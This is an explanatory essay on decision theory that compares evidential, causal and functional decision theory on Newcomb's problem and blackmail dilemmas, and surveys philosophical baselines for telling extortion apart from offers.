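# Extortion and precommitment: can a predictor exploit agents who follow functional decision theory?

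## Predictors, commitments and three decision theories

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what she wants and believes. Part of it deals with predictors, who forecast how an agent would respond to a situation and act on the forecast. A predictor can choose whom to threaten and whom to help based on how she expects each person to respond. This gives her an opportunity for extortion, which means demanding a concession by threatening harm that she would have no reason to inflict on someone she knew would never concede. It also gives the people she deals with a reason to commit to a response early.

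Suppose a blackmailer holds damaging secrets and can tell, before she writes to anyone, whether that person would pay for her silence. Publishing a secret brings her nothing, so she writes only to people who would pay. In a second case, a driver finds a stranger dying in the desert. The stranger has no cash but could pay once they reach the city, where the driver couldn't force him to. The driver can tell whether he would keep his word, and she rescues only people who would.

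Anyone who expects to meet the blackmailer or the driver would benefit from committing in advance to refuse the blackmailer and pay the driver. Once the letter has arrived, paying looks better than exposure, and once the traveller is safe in the city, keeping the money looks better than handing it over. A person who decides each matter as it comes, by what he can still bring about, therefore receives the blackmail letter and is refused the ride.

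### Schelling on binding oneself

Precommitment means fixing a later choice in advance, so that one will make it even if another choice then looks better. The economist Thomas Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he had the idea in graduate school, then spent five years observing it in foreign-aid and military negotiations before writing it up.

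One of Schelling's examples is the sale of a house. The buyer values it at $20,000, the seller knows this, and the buyer wants it for $16,000. Announcing that he will go no higher achieves little, because both men know that he would rather pay $18,000 than lose the house. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can only take the $16,000 or keep the house. Schelling also saw that the seller could get around this by finding the third person and offering a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet.

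Threats and promises face a harder version of the same problem. Slantchev (2014), in *Credible Commitments*, defines a threat as a pledge to impose costs if the opponent acts against one's wishes, and a promise as a pledge to provide benefits if he acts in accordance with them. Some threats are credible on their own. A shopkeeper who says he will cut his price if his competitor does would want to do so anyway. A threat is harder to believe when carrying it out would hurt both sides, such as ramming a car that will not give way or calling a costly strike over a few cents. The person who makes such a threat does not want to carry it out beforehand, and he still does not want to once it has failed, because the harm can no longer get him what he wanted. A target who works this out has no reason to believe him.

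Promises can fail for the same reason. Schelling imagines a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner. The prisoner would gladly promise not to inform on him, but once free he will have no reason to keep quiet. The two may search desperately for a way to make the promise binding and not find one. A threat, promise or refusal is credible when the other party has reason to expect its maker to carry it out, and the kidnapper has no such reason.

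The solution is to change those incentives or remove the choice, and to do so where the other side can see it. A driver who speeds up until he can no longer stop leaves it to the other driver to avoid the crash. Someone who makes a threat can sign a contract with a third party, or delegate the threat to an agent whose salary depends on carrying it out. Reputation works where there will be later dealings, because giving in now would weaken one's position later. It needs an audience, and it works better if one can divide a large threat into a series of small ones and show resolve at little loss on the first few. On promises, Schelling remarks that a corporation's "right" to be sued enables it to borrow money or sign a contract, and that in an earlier age people exchanged hostages. Slantchev classifies the ways of gaining credibility by whether they change one's freedom of action, one's future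 payoffs, or the risk.

A person under threat can use the same tools, but only before the threatener commits. If he has already bound himself to the course that the threatener wants to deter, the threat cannot change what he does, and the threatener can only harm them both by committing to it. But the ability to bind oneself is not always an advantage. Schelling observes in a footnote that being unable to make an enforceable promise can protect a person from extortion. His example is the secret ballot, which frustrates voters who would like to sell their votes but protects those who fear coercion.

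All these devices take foresight, and most require giving something up. Schelling thought it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way of committing themselves. Someone who receives an unexpected blackmail letter has had no reason to sign a commitment beforehand, so a theory of choice under which she would not need one is of interest.

### Newcomb's problem and the three theories

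Robert Nozick introduced Newcomb's problem in 1969, and decision theorists still use it to tell their theories apart. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only box B ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor who has been right 99 per cent of the time in similar cases has already forecast the agent's choice and left. If she predicted one-boxing, she put the million in box B. Otherwise she left it empty.

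| | Box B full | Box B empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, compared three theories on this problem and proposed the third of them. Agents of all three kinds pick the act with the highest expected utility:

EU(act) = Σ P(outcome, if act) × U(outcome)

Here U is how much the agent values an outcome, which in this case is just the money. The dispute is over the "if".

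*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that is the best news about how things will turn out. It weights each outcome by its ordinary conditional probability given the act, P(outcome | act). For an EDT agent, learning that she took only box B would make it 99 per cent likely that the box is full, so one-boxing has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Learning that she took both would make a full box only 1 per cent likely, so two-boxing has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. She therefore takes one box, and usually leaves with $1,000,000.

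*Causal decision theory* (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. It evaluates what would happen if the agent acted using P(outcome | do(act)), where the "do" operator, introduced by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means setting the act and changing only what lies causally downstream of it. The contents of box B are not downstream. Whatever probability *p* the CDT agent gives to a full box, it stays at *p* under both options, so one-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more. She therefore takes both boxes. The predictor usually foresees this and leaves box B empty, so she usually gets only $1,000. Defenders of CDT reply that she did the best she could in a bad situation, and that the predictor rewards irrationality.

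*Functional decision theory* (FDT) is the view that one should choose as if fixing the output of one's decision procedure wherever anyone runs or models that procedure. An FDT agent weighs each outcome by P(outcome | do(my procedure outputs this act)). She regards her choice as the result of a mathematical function that takes beliefs and goals as inputs and returns an act. The predictor forecasts her choice by modelling her, and so has in effect worked out the same function. When she imagines the function returning "take both", she therefore imagines the forecast changing to match and the box probably being empty. Her expected payoffs are the same as the EDT agent's, $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, so she too takes one box.

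The predictor could be much less accurate than this. With these payoffs, EDT and FDT agents still favour one-boxing if she is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time, assuming she is equally reliable about one-boxers and two-boxers.

### Subjunctive dependence

EDT and FDT agents do the same thing here for different reasons. Yudkowsky and Soares explain FDT's reason with two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048. They call the relation between the calculators subjunctive dependence: neither affects the other, but their results match because both compute the same function. Roughly the same relation holds between an agent and a predictor with a good model of her, and errors in the model weaken it without eliminating it. Two things can also be correlated without this dependence. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, the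 one in Tokyo would still be pink even if the owner in Paris had bought a green one.

Levinstein and Soares, in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, turn this into a variant of Newcomb's problem. Suppose that 99 per cent of blue-eyed people take both boxes, and that the predictor relies only on eye colour. An FDT agent then takes both boxes, because reaching a different conclusion would not have changed her eye colour. An EDT agent who did not know her eye colour could still favour one-boxing, because it would be evidence that her eyes are not blue and so that the opaque box contains the money. Levinstein and Soares summarise FDT's advice as "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action."

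Logic fixes a function's output, so an FDT agent who considers a different output has to ask what would follow if something logically impossible were true. FDT's proponents acknowledge that nobody has a full theory of such questions. Yudkowsky and Soares describe inferring subjunctive dependence from observation and experiment as perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT. In Newcomb's problem, the description of the case specifies what depends on what. When a threatener relies on hearsay and a few past dealings, it may be quite unclear whether her forecast depends on her target's reasoning or only on what sort of person he appears to be.

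### Acts and policies

In Newcomb's problem the agent chooses without having learned anything about the forecast, unlike the reader of a blackmail letter, who has learned a good deal. To show the difference, we can make box B transparent too and have the predictor fill it if she forecasts that the agent would leave box A behind *on seeing box B full*. The payoffs stay the same. A policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does in each situation she might meet. Here the agent might see box B full or empty, and in either case she can take box A or leave it, so she has four possible policies.

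| If box B is full | If box B is empty | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Take B only | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take B only | Take B only | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take B only | $10,010 |

Someone who waits until she sees a full box and then compares acts finds that taking both boxes gets her $1,001,000 and taking one gets her $1,000,000. CDT and EDT agents both reason this way and take the extra $1,000, so a competent predictor almost never shows them a full box. An FDT agent takes only the full box and leaves the $1,000 she can see. Many philosophers find this absurd. Schwarz, who reviewed the theory, holds that taking both is rational here even though those who do so mostly end up poorer. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, which itself defends a modified FDT, quotes a critic's joke that about one academic decision theorist accepts the theory.

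Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT in which the agent chooses between policies. In their paper, the agent chooses between single acts instead, because as far as they can tell the difference matters only in certain dilemmas with several agents. Extortion always involves at least two agents, so the policy version is safer to use here.

Part of Yudkowsky and Soares's case for leaving the $1,000 rests on precommitment. CDT and EDT agents who knew about the transparent boxes in advance would both bind themselves to take only box B. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to precommit to something, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had precommitted to it. An FDT agent does this without a bet, contract or warning. Schelling's devices both bound an agent and showed others the commitment, but FDT replaces only the binding. An FDT agent has no special way to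 show her resolve, so she relies on the predictor to detect it.

### What a predictor responds to

How an agent fares depends on what the predictor responds to. Newcomb's predictor responds to behaviour, so any agent who predictably takes one box can win her million, regardless of how or why the agent makes that choice. A predictor who goes by eye colour uses a trait that only correlates with the choice, so the agent's policy cannot affect her prediction. A third kind of predictor responds to the decision theory itself. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a mind reader who pays $1,000,000 to anyone who follows EDT. They concede that no theory is safe against predictors like this, since one can always invent a case that punishes the followers of any given theory.

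Their claim for FDT covers what they call fair problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the dilemma at hand. They report that they could not construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival. The notion of fairness is still informal, and they give a difficult case in which somebody keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punisher nominally responds only to behaviour, but she always punishes the FDT agent and may spare a CDT agent.

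The blackmailer and the driver look like fair cases, since each cares only about whether the other person would pay. An FDT agent refuses the blackmailer and pays the driver, and Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that such agents avoid giving anyone an incentive to extort them. That conclusion may be too quick. A driver who can see that the traveller will honour any bargain that saves his life has reason to demand a much higher price. A threatener who makes and carries out her threats whatever she predicts will not be deterred by a target's disposition to refuse. It remains open whether FDT gives its followers the commitments they need or makes them exploitable by predictors.

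## What separates extortion from an offer or a refusal to help

An FDT agent who refuses the blackmailer but pays the driver responds in opposite ways to demands that look similar. The blackmailer's terms are money or exposure, and the driver's are money or death in the desert. Scott Anderson's *Coercion*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that every ordinary offer has the same logical structure as a threat: one party will bring about some consequence if and only if the other does a certain thing. For example, a robber and a pharmaceutical company could both say "your money or your life".

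Philosophers usually distinguish threats from offers by comparing the outcome of refusing a proposal with a baseline outcome. The proposal is a threat if refusing would leave the recipient worse off than the baseline, and an offer if it would not. Extortion is a demand backed by a threat, so what counts as extortion depends on the baseline.

### Alice's button

*Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how threats work, gives a simple example. Alice and Bob start with $10,000 each and care only about how much they end up with. Alice can press a button that wipes out all of Bob's money, but pressing it costs her $500. She tells him that she will press it unless he pays her $1,000.

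| | Alice has | Bob has |
|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no demand | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Bob pays | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| Bob refuses and Alice presses | $9,500 | $0 |

The last two rows alone could describe a bargain, because Alice is $1,500 better off if Bob pays than if she presses the button, and Bob is $9,000 better off. The essay notes that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade. The difference is in the top row, where Alice leaves Bob alone and he keeps everything.

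The philosopher Hillel Steiner turned this comparison into a test, which Stevens's *Coercive Offers* sets out and criticises. Let *a* be how good things are for the recipient if he complies, *b* how good they are if he refuses, and *n* how good they would have been if no proposal had been made.

- Offer: *a* > *b* = *n*
- Threat: *n* > *a* > *b*
- "Throffer", a mixture of the two: *a* > *n* > *b*

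For Bob, *a* is $9,000, *b* is $0 and *n* is $10,000, so he faces a threat. If Alice instead promised him $200 for a trivial favour and said she would press the button if he refused, that would be a throffer. Stevens objects that a proposal can be an offer even when the recipient does better by turning it down. A wildly overpriced holiday, for example, is still an offer. So the test should compare *b* with *n*, and the hard part is deciding what *n* should be.

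There are three main candidates for the baseline. The moral baseline is what the other party owes you, the expected baseline is what would normally happen, and the strategic baseline is what the other party would do if she knew that you would never concede. Bob's baseline is $10,000 on all three, so Alice's demand is extortion on every definition. She owes it to him to leave his money alone, and people normally do leave each other's money alone. If she knew that he would never pay, she would not press the button, because pressing it would cost her $500 and gain her nothing.

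### Where the baselines diverge

Nozick, who introduced Newcomb's problem, also started the modern debate about threats with his essay "Coercion". He described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". But "expected" can refer to what we predict a person will do or to what we think she has a duty to do, and these can differ. Kiener, in *Coercion*, retells Nozick's best-known example. A slave owner beats his slave every morning, regardless of what the slave does. One day he says that he will skip the next beating if and only if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, since refusing leaves the slave no worse off than usual, but it is a threat compared with what the owner owes him, which is not to beat him at all.

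Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave prefers the one without beatings, so he faces a threat. In another of Nozick's cases, which *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers* discusses, a drug supplier tells an addict that he will sell the usual $20 dose only if the addict also performs some disagreeable task. The addict would rather go on buying as usual, so the baseline is the normal course of events and this too is a threat, although few people would say that the supplier owes him the drug.

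Michael Gorr asked why the recipient's preferences should matter only when the other two baselines disagree, and proposed that they should always decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that people can want almost anything, including free electricity, so on Gorr's account a company that cuts off customers who don't pay their bills would seem to be coercing them.

Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) is the most prominent defence of a moral baseline. On his view, a proposal is a threat if refusing would leave the recipient worse off than he ought to be, which often means the proposer would violate his rights. A threat coerces him only if he has no reasonable choice but to give in. This test gives the right answer about the slave, but we have to settle who owes what to whom before we can use it. Zimmerman's *Coercive Wage Offers* objects that this makes the dispute over whether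 capitalism coerces workers depend on a prior moral question, when both sides had thought they were arguing about freedom.

The expected baseline avoids moral questions, but it can change for reasons that have nothing to do with threats. *Coercion* (2026), a course handout, gives the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's objection that a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before, but has only made them a poorer offer.

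The strategic baseline depends on the other party's motives. Suppose a rival of Bob's will pay Alice $2,000 to press the button. After the $500 cost she would make $1,500, so she would press it even if she knew that Bob would never pay her. If she now asks Bob for $1,600 to leave it alone, his strategic baseline is $0 and her proposal is an offer, though it is still a threat on the moral baseline. Bob keeps $8,400 if he pays and nothing if he refuses, and a reputation for refusing would not have stopped her. The slave owner's proposal is also an offer in this sense if he would go on beating a slave who never did the task. The word is grotesque here, but it means only that a policy of refusing could not have spared the slave the harm.

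The strategic baseline also depends on when the other party learns that the target won't concede. Alice might sign a contract under which she forfeits $5,000 if Bob refuses and she fails to press the button. Once she has signed, she would press it even if she learned that he would never pay, so her demand would count as an offer under a baseline set at that point. But she would have had no reason to sign if she had known this beforehand. We therefore have to set the baseline before she signs to classify her demand as extortion.

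Zimmerman made a similar correction to Nozick's account. He imagined an employer who offers a destitute islander work for a pittance while preventing her from building a boat to leave. The job is better than starving, but Zimmerman compared it with the life she could have had without the employer's interference and concluded that the offer was coercive. The offer is also coercive under the strategic baseline if the employer keeps her on the island only because he expects her to accept the pittance.

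### Food, fidelity and rescue

The table shows how several harder cases come out. "Disputed" means that people disagree about whether there is a duty to help.

| Who makes the demand | Moral baseline | Expected baseline | Strategic baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grain seller with other customers | Disputed | Offer | Offer |
| Spouse who wants an affair | Extortion | Extortion | Offer |
| Spouse who wants only the money | Extortion | Extortion | Extortion |
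| Driver who would otherwise drive on | Disputed | Depends on local custom | Offer |
| Driver who would otherwise have helped | Disputed | Depends on local custom | Extortion |

A grain seller asks a starving family for its savings in exchange for grain. If the family would never pay, she would sell the grain to someone else, so a policy of refusing gets them nothing. The policy would help them if she had a surplus about to rot and would rather give it away than watch them starve. It would also help if she were someone who would block the road to relief carts to make the family buy from her, because she would have no reason to block it if she knew they would never pay.

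Suppose a wife tells her husband that she will have an affair unless he pays her. She promised to be faithful, and he had good reason to expect it, so the affair would leave him below both the moral and the expected baseline. Whether it would also leave him below the strategic baseline depends on her motive. If she wants the affair for its own sake, she would have it anyway, and his money buys something he wouldn't otherwise get. If the affair appeals to her only as a way to raise money, she is extorting him. The moral verdict can also change with the circumstances. If she wants a divorce and is free to leave, many people would think it acceptable for her husband to pay her to stay.

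Each of the two drivers comes across a stranger dying in the desert and tells him that she will leave him there unless he agrees to pay. The first has no interest in helping and would drive past anyone who would never pay. Without a deal he dies, whether or not she makes the proposal, so *b* = *n* and her proposal is an ordinary offer. The second would gladly have driven him for free, but she can see that he would pay, so she pretends not to care. If she had known that he would never pay, she would have given him a free ride, so *n* > *a* > *b* and she is extorting him. If he refused, she might relent, which would mean she was bluffing, or she might harden herself and leave him. Either way, her only reason to threaten to leave him was the prospect of payment.

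The moral baseline can't separate these two drivers, because they owe the stranger the same thing. What they owe is also unclear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* observes that throwing someone overboard would violate her rights, but that it is less clear whether refusing her an easy rescue would. If it wouldn't, a rescuer could demand an exorbitant payment from a drowning person without threatening or coercing her. Similarly, under the strategic baseline, the indifferent driver's proposal remains an offer however much she asks for.

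### The boulder

Some dangers arise regardless of anyone's policy for responding to threats. *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, recommends treating a stone with "Threat" written on it like any other threatener, because people will then throw fewer stones at you. It also advises not giving in when you know nothing about a threatener's payoffs. A reader objected that this can't be right about a boulder that suddenly rolls towards your car, because you should swerve even though you know nothing about its payoffs.

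The reader is right about the boulder, and the strategic baseline shows why. The boulder would keep rolling towards a driver who never swerved, so a policy of standing firm would only get her hit. Nobody is making a demand, and swerving won't cause more boulders to fall. A driver who used only the expected baseline, and refused to give way to anything that left her worse off than normal, would be crushed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts coercers with the weather in the same way. If people are known to be unyielding, coercion becomes less worthwhile, but storms are no less likely.

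If someone rolled boulders at drivers *because* they swerve, the strategic baseline would apply to that person and her reasons. An unconditional threatener, who makes threats and carries them out whatever she predicts, is harder to classify. She is as unresponsive as a boulder by the time she makes her demand, but she may have become so because she expected people to pay.

### Accepting trades and refusing extortion

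How well a rule such as "accept trades, refuse extortion" works depends on the baseline used to tell the two apart. *Factors of extortion scenarios* defends such a rule on the usual grounds that giving in to extortion encourages others to extort you, whereas a successful bargain encourages them to trade with you. That reason applies only where other people's conduct depends on whether you would pay. Someone who used the moral baseline would refuse Alice even when a rival was paying her, and would lose $10,000 to save $1,600. Someone who used the expected baseline could fall victim to a gang that smashed his windows every night for a month and then offered to stop for a fee, because by then he would expect broken windows and the fee would look like a fair price for an improvement.

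The strategic baseline does better in these cases, but it requires knowledge that the other party has a strong reason to hide. The willing driver gains by seeming indifferent, and Alice would gain by seeming to enjoy destruction. Mistakes can do serious harm. Suppose that a stranded traveller values his life at $1,000,000, that every driver asks for $1,000 if she expects him to pay, and that all of them predict him correctly. A policy of paying always leaves him with the equivalent of $999,000. If his policy is to refuse, willing drivers take him for free and indifferent ones leave him to die. If a proportion *q* of drivers are willing, refusing is worth *q* × $1,000,000 on average, so it is the better policy only if more than 99.9 per cent of drivers are willing.

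The strategic baseline can give the wrong answer even when everyone's motives are fully known. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives Bob a button of his own, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his. He says he will press it if she presses hers. If he knew that nothing would deter her, pressing it would cost him $1,000 and gain him nothing, so under the strategic definition he is also extorting her. If Alice refused to give in to any extortion, she would have to ignore his warning. The essay avoids this problem by treating retaliation as a separate category, in which one party harms another only in response to a harmful or uncooperative act.

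Ordinary haggling is also hard to classify. Suppose a seller would accept $16,000 for his house if he knew that the buyer would go no higher, but holds out for $18,000. If "never concede" means never paying more than $16,000, the seller is committing extortion, because he is threatening to withhold a sale that he would otherwise have made. By the same reasoning, a buyer who would pay $18,000 if he had to, but insists on $16,000, is extorting the seller. A more sensible reading of "never concede" is never paying anything. In that case the seller would keep the house, so he is making an offer.

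Several writers doubt that a single baseline is enough. Wertheimer held that different baselines suit different questions. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes its "default option" as vague, and suggests that the relevant test may be whether a practice leaves the average agent better or worse off than if it did not exist. Its example is a law that punishes people who fail to help in an emergency. If a pure egoist would by default have walked past, the law is technically extortion, but most people have reason to support it.

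One could instead define extortion as any demand that an agent benefits from being known to refuse. The rule would then always be right, but it wouldn't help, because an agent would have to work out whether she benefits from refusing before she could apply it. An FDT agent doesn't need the label, because she can compare what she would get from a policy of paying with what she would get from a policy of refusing, given how the other party would respond to each. For Bob, the better policy depends on how well Alice can predict him and on whether the chance of $1,000 is worth the risk of having to spend $500.

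## How a predictor chooses whom to threaten

Before Alice demands $1,000 from Bob, she has to estimate whether he would pay, because pressing her button for nothing would cost her $500. She then decides whether to threaten him. If she does, Bob decides whether to pay, and if he refuses, she must either press the button or back down.

Bob decides after he receives the threat. If he couldn't bind himself in advance and believes Alice will carry it out, he pays. Alice can predict this before she threatens him, which is why she chooses him. None of Bob's choices looks bad at the time, but he ends up $1,000 poorer than someone Alice knew would refuse.

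The threat also has to be credible. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that a threatener who follows CDT might be unable to commit to carrying out a threat, in which case her targets could ignore her. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, the economist Daniel Ellsberg (1968) listed binding oneself and putting up a forfeit, as in Schelling's examples, as solutions. He also listed appearing irrational and making the victim unsure of what would be rational. Suppose Alice has signed her $5,000 forfeit contract and will certainly press the button if Bob refuses.

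### When a threat is worth making

A threat costs its maker something when it fails, as Slantchev observes, whereas a promise costs its maker something when it succeeds. A threatener therefore wants to pick people who will give in. Let D be the amount she demands, E the cost to her of carrying out the threat, k the cost of making it, and q the probability that the target pays. She receives D if he pays, spends E if he doesn't, and spends k either way:

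Expected gain = qD − (1 − q)E − k

This is positive when

q > (E + k)/(D + E)

For Alice, D is $1,000, E is $500 and k is zero, so she should threaten Bob if the chance that he will pay is more than one third. If it cost her $100 to find him and deliver the message, the chance would have to be more than 40 per cent. If k were as large as D, the threshold would be 1, and the threat wouldn't be worth making even to someone who was certain to pay.

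The harm to Bob doesn't appear in the formula. It matters to Alice only because people are more likely to pay when they have more to lose. A larger demand lowers her threshold, to one in eleven if she asks for $5,000, but it may also make Bob less likely to pay.

Bob can raise the threshold by making the threat more expensive for Alice to carry out. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that if he is certain to retaliate with his own button, which destroys $2,000 of her money, it is as if her button cost her $2,500. She would then need to be more than 71 per cent sure that he would pay.

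Suppose Alice could threaten any of 100 people in Bob's position, 20 of whom would pay. If she can't predict which ones would pay, each has a 20 per cent chance of paying, which is below one third. Threatening all of them would bring in $20,000 and cost her $40,000, so she threatens no one.

Now suppose she can predict each person's response with 90 per cent accuracy. She picks out 18 of the 20 people who would pay, and mistakenly picks out 8 of the 80 who wouldn't. If she threatens only these 26 people, she collects $18,000 and spends $4,000 on pressing the button, so prediction makes extortion profitable even though most people would refuse to pay.

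People who would pay are nine times as likely to receive a threat as those who would refuse. But the eight refusers she misjudges lose everything, and they would have been safe if Alice couldn't predict. If 50 of the 100 would pay, her forecasts help refusers, because without them she would threaten everyone, and with them she spares 45 of the 50 refusers. Whether her forecasts help or harm refusers therefore depends on how many others would pay.

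### The Baron and the Countess

*The Blackmail Equation*, a LessWrong post that sets out a model of Yudkowsky's, shows how a threatener could choose blackmail by comparing policies. A baron and a countess have had an affair, and each would lose 100 units of utility if it were exposed. The Baron considers asking for 10 units for his silence. He has four policies, and he evaluates each by assuming that the Countess will take it as given and choose her best response.

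| The Baron's policy | If she pays | If she doesn't pay | Her best response | Baron's payoff | Countess's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not a word" | Silence | Silence | Don't pay | 0 | 0 |
| "Blabbermouth" | Exposure | Exposure | Don't pay | −100 | −100 |
| "Anti-blackmail" | Exposure | Silence | Don't pay | 0 | 0 |
| "Blackmail" | Silence | Exposure | Pay | 10 | −10 |

The Baron chooses blackmail because it is the only policy that gains him anything. The post argues that it doesn't matter how much exposure would hurt him, as long as he can commit to it. He could even vow to burn down his own palace if the Countess refuses, because she will pay and he will never have to do it.

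This is true only if he is certain that she will pay. With a demand of 10 and a cost of 100, his threshold is 100/110, so he needs to be about 91 per cent sure. If he were 99 per cent sure, he could make a threat that would cost up to 990 units to carry out, but burning down the palace might well cost more.

The model also assumes that the Baron has an advantage, because he can choose a rule that depends on what the Countess does, while she can only pay or not pay. Yudkowsky calls this position a "superior epistemic vantage", and the post notes that two people can't both hold it over each other. If the Countess could also choose a rule, she might choose never to pay a blackmailer, and the Baron would then do better to keep quiet.

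Readers of the post disagreed about what the Countess would need to do. One argued that whoever precommits first wins, because vowing to refuse is useless once the Baron has bound himself to carry out his threat. Another replied that "first" means little for an agent whose source code already determines what it will do in every situation, and that such an agent can only let the other side know what it will do. This reply is close to the thinking behind FDT. The Countess need not have taken a vow before the Baron wrote to her, provided that she would refuse and he can tell that she would.

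The Countess could also get help. In the post, her brother the Archduke warns the Baron that he will shoot the Baron if he blackmails her. The Baron would be shot for making the threat whether or not she paid, so the warning raises k, and a high enough k deters even a blackmailer who is sure of his money. Bob's button raises only E, which doesn't matter to a threatener who is certain that she will never have to carry out her threat.

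### Mechanical Blackmail

A threatener can automate her threat so that she never has to decide whether to carry it out. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes such a case, which Yudkowsky and Soares retell as Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her target. She has written a program that would publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000. Once she starts the program, she can't stop it, and it will publish the information unless the target sends her $1,000 within 24 hours.

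The blackmailer predicts her target perfectly, and she starts the program only if she predicts that he would pay on receiving her letter. Even if her predictions were fallible, with E at $1,000,000 and D at $1,000 she would need to be more than 99.9 per cent sure of payment for the threat to be worthwhile.

Once the letter has arrived, a CDT agent reasons that the program is already running and that nothing he does now can change that. Paying will cost him $1,000 and refusing will cost him $1,000,000, so he pays. An EDT agent also pays because, given that he has received the letter, news that he will pay is much better than news that he will refuse. The blackmailer foresees both responses, so she targets both agents. Either agent would have paid for a chance to bind himself to refuse, if someone had offered it early enough.

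An FDT agent compares what would happen if his decision procedure returned "pay" in response to such a letter with what would happen if it returned "refuse". If it returned "pay", the blackmailer would have predicted this and started the program, and the agent would lose $1,000. If it returned "refuse", she would have predicted that and left him alone. He therefore refuses, so she never writes to him.

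The FDT agent uses the letter in his hand to recognize that he is choosing his response to a letter and not what to do on an ordinary day. But he doesn't use it to dismiss the possibility that no letter would have come, because that possibility depends on the response he is choosing. Soares and Fallenstein, who call this approach policy selection, suggest that he is, in a sense, acting as if he can't tell whether he has really received the threat or is only part of the blackmailer's forecast. Critics such as Schwarz deny that this makes it rational to refuse once the program is running.

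### A commitment that CDT agents turn down

Soares and Fallenstein argue that a CDT agent can be open to blackmail even if it has an opportunity to commit itself in time. In a case they call Retro Blackmail, the agent is an AI system that trades on the stock market, and the blackmailer is a researcher who can predict such a system perfectly from its source code. He has written a virus that, if released, would cost him and the agent $150 million each unless the agent pays him $100 million. Before he decides whether to release it, the agent gets a chance to rewrite itself so that it would refuse to pay, but he already has a copy of its original code.

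If the agent would take this chance to change itself so that it refuses to pay, the researcher could have learned that from the original code, and he would not release the virus. But a CDT agent turns the chance down, because the researcher bases his forecast on the earlier copy, and nothing the agent does now can causally affect what he finds there. If he has concluded that the agent will pay, he will release the virus regardless, and an agent that had committed itself to refusing would lose $150 million instead of $100 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that if a CDT agent were certain that the researcher's model of it would decline the change, it would pay $49 million to stop anyone from making it.

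Choosing between policies isn't enough by itself, because a version of CDT that did this would refuse to pay in Mechanical Blackmail, where the forecast depends causally on the policy, but would still pay in Retro Blackmail. The agent also has to recognise that the researcher's model of it will produce the same decision it makes, a relation FDT's proponents call subjunctive dependence. An FDT agent would accept the change, or would refuse to pay without it.

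### XOR Blackmail

Predictors can also take money from EDT agents without threatening them. In XOR Blackmail, a homeowner has heard a rumour that his house has termites, which would cost him $1,000,000. An honest but greedy predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. She also forecasts whether he would send her $1,000 if she wrote to ask for it. She sends the letter only if exactly one of these statements is true:

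- There are no termites, and he will pay on receiving the letter.
- There are termites, and he will not pay on receiving the letter.

The letter explains all this. The name comes from the logician's "exclusive or", or XOR, which means that one of two statements is true but not both. There are four possible outcomes:

| | Homeowner who would pay | Homeowner who would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| No termites | Gets the letter and loses $1,000 | Gets no letter and loses nothing |
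| Termites | Gets no letter and loses $1,000,000 | Gets the letter and loses $1,000,000 |

Someone who would pay is $1,000 worse off than someone who would refuse if the house is sound, and no better off if it isn't. But an EDT agent who has received the letter considers only the two cases in which it arrives. He can be sure that there are no termites and he will lose only $1,000 if he pays, and that there are termites and he will lose $1,000,000 if he refuses. So he pays, even though paying has no effect on whether there are termites.

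A CDT agent refuses because the house either has termites or it doesn't, and sending money won't change that. An FDT agent also refuses, but for a different reason. He accepts that his response affects whether he gets the letter, because the predictor has modelled his reasoning. It doesn't affect whether he has termites, so paying would only change the circumstances in which he hears from her. *Cheating Death in Damascus* gives the calculation, in which *t* is the probability of termites:

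EU(pay) = −$1,001,000 × *t* − $1,000 × (1 − *t*)

EU(refuse) = −$1,000,000 × *t*

Refusing comes out $1,000 ahead whatever *t* is, but that figure slightly overstates the cost of paying because it includes the $1,000 payment even when there are termites and the letter never comes. On the figures in the table, refusing is better by $1,000 × (1 − *t*), so it is still the better policy unless termites are certain.

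Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference between CDT and FDT with two agents who each have termites, receive the letter and refuse to pay. They ask what would have happened if each agent had paid. The CDT agent says that he would still have received the letter and had termites, and would have been $1,000 poorer. His answer implies that the predictor, who is never wrong, would have made a mistake. The FDT agent says that the predictor would have forecast his payment and not sent the letter. Both agents refuse here, but in Mechanical Blackmail the same difference leads the CDT agent to pay.

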